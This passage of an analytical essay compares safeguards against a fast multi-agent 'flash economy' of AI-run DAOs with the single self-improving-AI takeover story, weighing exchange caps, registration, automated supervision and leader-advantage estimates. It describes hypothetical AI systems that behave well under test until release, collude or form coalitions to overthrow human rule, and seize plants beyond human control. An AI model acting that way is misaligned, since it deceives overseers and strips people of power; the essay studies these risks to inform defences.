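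A separate currency could also reduce permeability. Agents would use it to trade with each other, and regulators would control its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose regulators let all DAOs together exchange at most $100 million a day. Over 180 days, the DAOs could take out at most $18 billion, even if one of them was worth $1 trillion on paper. With a fixed daily cap, the total they can take out grows at most linearly, even if their wealth inside grows exponentially. A cap set as a percentage of the DAOs' wealth wouldn't have this effect, because it would rise with that wealth.

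Critch's GasCoin is already a separate currency, but companies accept it directly. A cap on exchanges would fail if mining companies could pay their suppliers and staff in GasCoin, or if DAOs traded services for ore. Regulators would have to limit those deals too. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, so some exchange would always remain.

### Registration and automated supervision

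Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving agents digital credentials, which an issuer signs and a trading partner can check. For example, a marketplace might certify that an agent has completed past deals honestly, and regulators could revoke the credential if the agent broke the rules. The law could even ban dealing with unregistered agents.

Registration has little value if an agent can operate without it, or if the entries are as unreliable as those that Xiong and colleagues examined. It would matter much more if banks, power companies and land registries refused to deal with unregistered agents. A DAO might still pay a person to sign on its behalf, so the register would need to record who makes the decisions.

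Tomašev and colleagues propose supervising registered agents at several levels. Automated supervisors would watch transactions and enforce simple rules in real time. Other software would investigate suspicious cases and could temporarily freeze an account or hold a payment. People would decide only the hardest cases, using records that nobody can alter.

Suppose agents make 10 million transactions a day, the supervisors flag one in 1,000, and the software settles 99% of those. People then receive the remaining 100 cases a day. If transactions doubled every 30 days, people would receive more than 100,000 cases a day after ten months. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, similarly warns that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. Supervisors that run on the same models as the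 agents may also miss what the agents miss.

Reid and colleagues distinguish agents inside one organisation, agents that several organisations deploy under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. An organisation can stop everything in its own system, but it has less control over a shared system and very little over the open internet. Critch's DAOs operate on the open internet, which lacks safeguards such as common standards for identifying agents.

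### How the safeguards would fare in Critch's story

| Safeguard | Where it could act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trading halts | If DAO trading moves share prices sharply | Prices may rise gradually |
| Limits at each company | Deals with DAOs, by day 150 | Each deal stays within its limit |
| Batch auctions | Purchases of standard goods | DAOs make private deals |
| Cap on exchanging GasCoin | Before the DAOs pay for mines and plants | Companies spend GasCoin directly |
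| Registration | From day 30, when the first DAOs appear | People sign for unregistered DAOs |
| Automated supervision | From the first deals | No single deal breaks a rule |
| Human approval of major contracts | Before construction starts, by month 6 | Officials like the results and approve |

Price limits would work poorly in this story because they depend on a visible warning sign, and rising profits would tend to lift share prices for most of the first year. House prices do fall once the free homes appear, but a rule that responded to that fall would have to stop people from receiving them.

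A different rule could limit a country's dependence on DAOs, for instance by automatically blocking new contracts once DAOs supplied 1% of its food. If their share doubled every 30 days, officials would have about 100 days before it reached 10%. Such a rule would need reliable records of who controls each supplier, because DAOs could otherwise avoid the threshold by dividing their business among many companies. Governments would also have to adopt it before the free food arrived, because afterwards the rule would restrict something people like.

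### Which remedies speed takes away

Speed makes lawsuits largely useless as a remedy and weaker as a deterrent. A DAO that expects its plants to be beyond a court's reach within one year has much less reason to be careful now than a company that expects to pay damages in five years.

It also removes the chance to learn from early accidents. Exchanges introduced their first circuit breakers more than 30 years before the halts of March 2020, and had two failures to learn from in between. The SEC now requires exchanges to report within six months of any market-wide halt, which is quick by regulatory standards. If officials had noticed the DAOs' news sites on day 90 and taken six months to report on them, the report would have been finished in month nine, after construction had begun.

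Automatic rules become more valuable as events speed up, but they have to work the first time. China could withdraw its circuit breaker after four days because the damage was mostly to share prices. A rule that cut off food suppliers by mistake could do more harm, so governments would need to test it beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues recommend trials in small settings, such as a university's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. The trials would reveal some faults, though agents might behave differently when more was at stake.

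In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch proposes reducing the pressure to compete, a safeguard that doesn't depend on speed. He doesn't specify a policy for this, but one possibility is a delay that applies to everyone. If every company had to wait two days before starting a new plant, a company could use those days to check its plans without falling behind its rivals.

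Spare capacity also helps at any speed, if people build it in advance. Breeden asked whether banks need systems, like Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, that let one institution take over another's basic functions after a cyberattack. The equivalent for food would be farms that people could run without a DAO's machines. Governments could then shut down a dangerous supplier without causing a famine.

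### Would countries compete the safeguards away?

Competition between countries could seriously weaken these safeguards. In one version of Critch's production web, governments demand detailed reports from automated companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies. Those countries boom, and the stricter ones must follow or lose influence. Tomašev and colleagues see a similar difficulty with permeability, which depends on everyone's choices and is not controlled by any single country or company.

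The history of circuit breakers gives some grounds for hope. Most major stock markets adopted them after the United States did, according to Vereckey, and China dropped its version because it worked badly, not because investors had moved to markets without one. Critch also cites research showing that competition sometimes raises safety standards, depending on the industry.

A circuit breaker mainly protects the market that installs it, and may attract investors to that market. It is harder for one market to keep slowing down profitable deals when others do not. Exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, so they have little reason to adopt batch auctions, which would make speed less valuable. Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions for many years, most recently every five seconds, but switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

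How far a country would fall behind by adopting strict rules alone depends on how fast the machine economy grows. If its industry stood still for a year while a rival's doubled, the rival would gain a twofold lead. If the rival's industry doubled every month, the lead would be about 4,000-fold. Estimates for real industry are much closer to one doubling a year, so a large country could probably accept the delay while it negotiated with others. It could also refuse to buy from automated companies that ignored its rules, or to sell them machinery. That threat would work only while the companies still needed its customers or factories.

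## Fast failure with many AI systems compared with one

Most of these safeguards regulate dealings between AI systems, so they would do little in the classic story of an AI takeover, which involves only one system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized that story. A project builds an AI system that is good at AI research, and the system uses this skill to improve itself. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one, a process called an intelligence explosion. The system soon gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could take over the world if it tried. If its goals differ from those its developers intended, nobody can correct it. Pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that much thinking about AI policy assumes that a large enough lead in AI would give someone this power.

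| | One self-improving system | Flash economy |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | One system with the wrong goals | Many DAOs with crude goals that trade and compete |
| Visible warning | Perhaps only in the developer's own tests | Months of deals, building sites and free goods |
| Point of no return | When the system has improved far beyond human ability | When people depend on the DAOs and can't seize their plants |
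| Who could stop it | The developer, before release | Companies, banks, courts and governments, for most of the first year |

The single system starts with hardly any money, machines or allies, so it must be capable enough to overpower everyone without them. The DAOs acquire money and factories from willing partners before anyone opposes them, so they can succeed with less ability, but they need more time and a great deal of human cooperation.

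The warning signs also differ. In the classic story, they are in one laboratory, where a careful developer might find them, although a system that understood the tests could behave well until its release. In the flash economy, they are public, but no single company or agency sees many of them, and most look like good news.

One developer could prevent the classic disaster by not releasing the system, but if a rival were only a few months behind, this might just postpone it. So the size of the leader's advantage matters in both scenarios.

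### Does speed favour one winner?

Clarke and Martin describe two extremes. In one, AI speeds up research so much that a year brings as much progress as a century does today. A project with a one-year lead would then be as far ahead as one with a 100-year lead today, and could probably dominate everyone else. In the other, AI speeds up all of society equally, including the ways rivals learn from each other. A one-year lead would then be as hard to get as a 100-year lead is today.

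They expect something in between. Sharing and copying depend partly on people and institutions, which AI speeds up less than it does research. A faster takeoff should therefore make a single winner more likely, but they are very unsure how large this effect is.

A simple ratio makes the argument clearer. Suppose a rival is now where the leader was a time L ago, and ability doubles every D. The leader's ability has doubled L/D times since then, so

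leader's advantage = 2^(L / D)

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives both the doubling time and the lag of open models for hacking. Lyptus Research measured a model's ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks it could complete. This length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trailed the leading models by about 5.7 months. That lag is about one doubling, so the leading models could handle tasks twice as long as open models could, three hours compared with an hour and a half.

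If ability doubled every month and rivals still took 5.7 months to catch up, the leader's advantage would be about 52-fold. If copying sped up just as much, rivals would catch up in a month and the advantage would still be twofold. Faster progress therefore favours a single winner only if it shortens the doubling time (D) by a larger factor than the rivals' lag (L).

The formula doesn't define a decisive advantage. A model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as powerful, and a lead in software may be of little use to someone without factories or an army.

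### How far rivals trail today

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the easiest followers to measure. Researchers estimate their lag by finding an older closed model with a similar test score and comparing the release dates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such estimates.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?* found a longer lag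 on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen.

The last column below uses the 5.7-month doubling time for hacking throughout, so it is only a rough guide for the general tests.

| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag of open models | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months | 1.4-fold |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months | 1.6-fold |
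| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months | 1.6- to 2.3-fold |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months | 2.1- to 2.3-fold |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4–6 months | 1.6- to 2.1-fold |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8–10 months | 2.6- to 3.4-fold |

The leading companies are even closer to each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark all came out between February and April 2026 and scored between 155 and 160 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, with overlapping margins of error. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that some large customers avoid long contracts with AI companies so they can switch when another company takes the lead. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the newest open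 models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth.

No developer has a commanding lead on these measures, but the measures could understate the leaders' advantage. A developer that uses a model internally for three months before releasing it is three months further ahead than the release dates suggest. Followers may also depend on the leaders. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If the leaders stopped selling access to their best models, followers would have less to copy and L could grow.

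### Kokotajlo's case for one winner

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined the leaders doing that. He assumed a slower takeoff, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, and still put the chance that one AI project could take over the world at 30% or more.

His argument starts from military history, where new kinds of warship repeatedly made whole fleets obsolete within a decade or so. He thinks a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world, and that none did because several powers advanced together. If progress were 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be enough, and if it were 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would be.

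A project could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but a company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. Even with spies in the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union didn't have its own bomb until four years after the United States.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose the leader has 300 secret discoveries and its rivals make 100 a year, so they need three years to catch up. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rivals need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret discoveries.

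He compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project keeps all its discoveries secret, L stays the same while D shrinks, so the leader's advantage grows. But if 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. The wind represents published research, which makes L shrink along with D, so the leader's advantage hardly changes.

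The outcome therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, because the best AI also makes the fastest improvements. This holds only if rivals can't copy those improvements or make up for them with more computing power.

After the correction, Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He thought it wouldn't have to fight the US government, because it might gain control of it through lobbying and other political methods. When a reader suggested that leaks and spying would speed up less than research, he agreed that this favoured a single winner, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect he had missed.

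### Critch's case for several

Critch argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that competition favours the fastest builders. This is a reason to expect several rivals to have self-copying factories, but it doesn't explain why those rivals would stay equally strong. At the story's sixfold daily growth, a DAO that started three days before another would have 216 times as many factories. Yet the leading DAO agrees to divide the Earth with the other two.

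The leading DAO might have good reasons to agree. If one DAO makes machine tools and another makes chips, neither can grow for long without the other. The leader could also lose more from a war than it would gain. Rodriguez summarises an interview whose guests apply this reasoning to nuclear weapons. Even a country with much better AI can't test a first strike on the real target, so it can't be nearly certain of success. A strike that destroyed 95% of an enemy's 200 warheads would leave ten. In Critch's story the nuclear weapons are already gone, so the weaker DAOs would need some other way to deter an attack.

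A fast takeoff can stay multipolar if the technology spreads from the start, if the rivals need each other's products, or if even the weaker ones can do unacceptable damage. CoinMart's open release spreads the bargaining software from the start, but not what each DAO learns later.

### When many systems act as one

Even if no single system wins, several systems might not check each other. If they run on the same model, they may share its faults, much as similar trading agents sell at the same time. Suppose each of ten companies builds its own model, and each model has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would turn it against people. The chance that at least one model is faulty is about 65%, but the sound ones could help detect and contain it. If all ten companies use copies of one model, the chance of a fault is 10%, but if there is one, no sound system is left.

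Copies of one model may also find it easier to work together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents can exchange information very quickly and that copies are less likely to have conflicting aims.

Systems with different aims could still join forces. In the discussion of his review, Kokotajlo described powerful AI systems forming a coalition to overthrow the existing human-led order. They would have to identify and trust each other without alerting anyone. The simulated traders learned to collude without communicating, but they needed many rounds of practice, and a coalition against humanity might get only one attempt.

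A negotiated division requires less trust, because each side can keep arming itself against the others. *The Polarity Problem* argues that people are less likely to lose their power with several superintelligent systems than with one. Colonial history suggests a limit to this argument. Kokotajlo notes that only the other great powers stopped any one great power from taking all of Africa and Asia. But the great powers divided much of that territory among themselves, and they agreed on rules for claiming African land at a conference in Berlin in 1884–85 to which they invited no African state. Rivalry between the DAOs would protect people only if at least one DAO needed their help or cared about them.

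### General intelligence spread over many agents

Tomašev and colleagues question the distinction between one system and many in another way. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do, but they think it could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which could do all those tasks alone.

One example is a group of agents that produces a financial report. A coordinating agent asks one agent to find news and company filings, a second to extract the figures, and a third to write code that analyses the trends. It then combines their results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone. Businesses have a reason to build such groups because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks. Common communication standards help agents find and hire each other.

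A patchwork could develop gradually, with no clear moment of arrival, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinating program. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) finds such a sudden change in a mathematical model of agents that take on different roles. In the model, better message routing or clearer communication can make a group start coordinating its work while every agent stays the same, so tests of individual agents wouldn't detect the change.

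Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring groups of agents by tracking the hardest tasks they can complete together, how quickly new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether some agents form lasting clusters that exchange a lot of information. A patchwork might also include people, if it set the goals and hired them for narrow or physical jobs. Critch's DAOs, for example, hire carpenters and mining companies.

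The DAOs might therefore also make their sudden gain in ability by day 90 just by dividing work among themselves better. The patchwork is still a hypothesis, though, and it becomes less important as single models learn to do more tasks alone. The two forms could also coexist. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that even a single AGI might operate in an economy with less capable agents and people, so oversight should be able to detect general intelligence in either form.

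### What experts thought in 2021

Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance how likely different scenarios were to be the cause if AI had led to an existential catastrophe. On average, respondents gave 16% to a single superintelligent system and a combined 34% to two slower scenarios by Christiano that involve many systems. In one, the systems pursue easily measured targets until people have lost most of their influence. In the other, the systems seek power and seize it during a crisis. Respondents gave war and misuse 26% together, and other scenarios 25%.

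The survey had no question about the flash economy, so its results don't show how likely respondents thought it was. The results are also five years old. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked about the chance of human extinction from AI, but not whether one system or many would cause it.

### Different remedies

In the classic story, aligning the one system or keeping it switched off would be enough. In the flash economy, every system would have to be aligned. If Critch is right that competition erodes alignment, people would also need rules for how the systems deal with each other.

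Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: the design of the markets, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. If each layer missed one danger in ten for unrelated reasons, all four would miss only one in 10,000. If all four relied on the same AI model, they could miss the same dangers, and together they might miss close to one in ten.

Measures against one kind of failure can make the other more likely. Publishing a model's weights makes a single winner less likely, because it helps rivals catch up. But AISI notes that developers can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Keeping the best models in a few laboratories makes them easier to stop, but it also makes it easier for one laboratory to pull ahead.

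A lead can also give a developer time for safety work. A developer six months ahead can test for almost six months and still release first. If research and copying both became ten times as fast, its advantage over its rivals would be unchanged, but its lead would shrink to about 18 days. Kokotajlo hoped that a project with an aligned AI might use its lead to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. In a flash economy, dozens of DAOs start from the same public software, so none has a lead that gives it time to be cautious, and a delay would have to apply to all of them at once.
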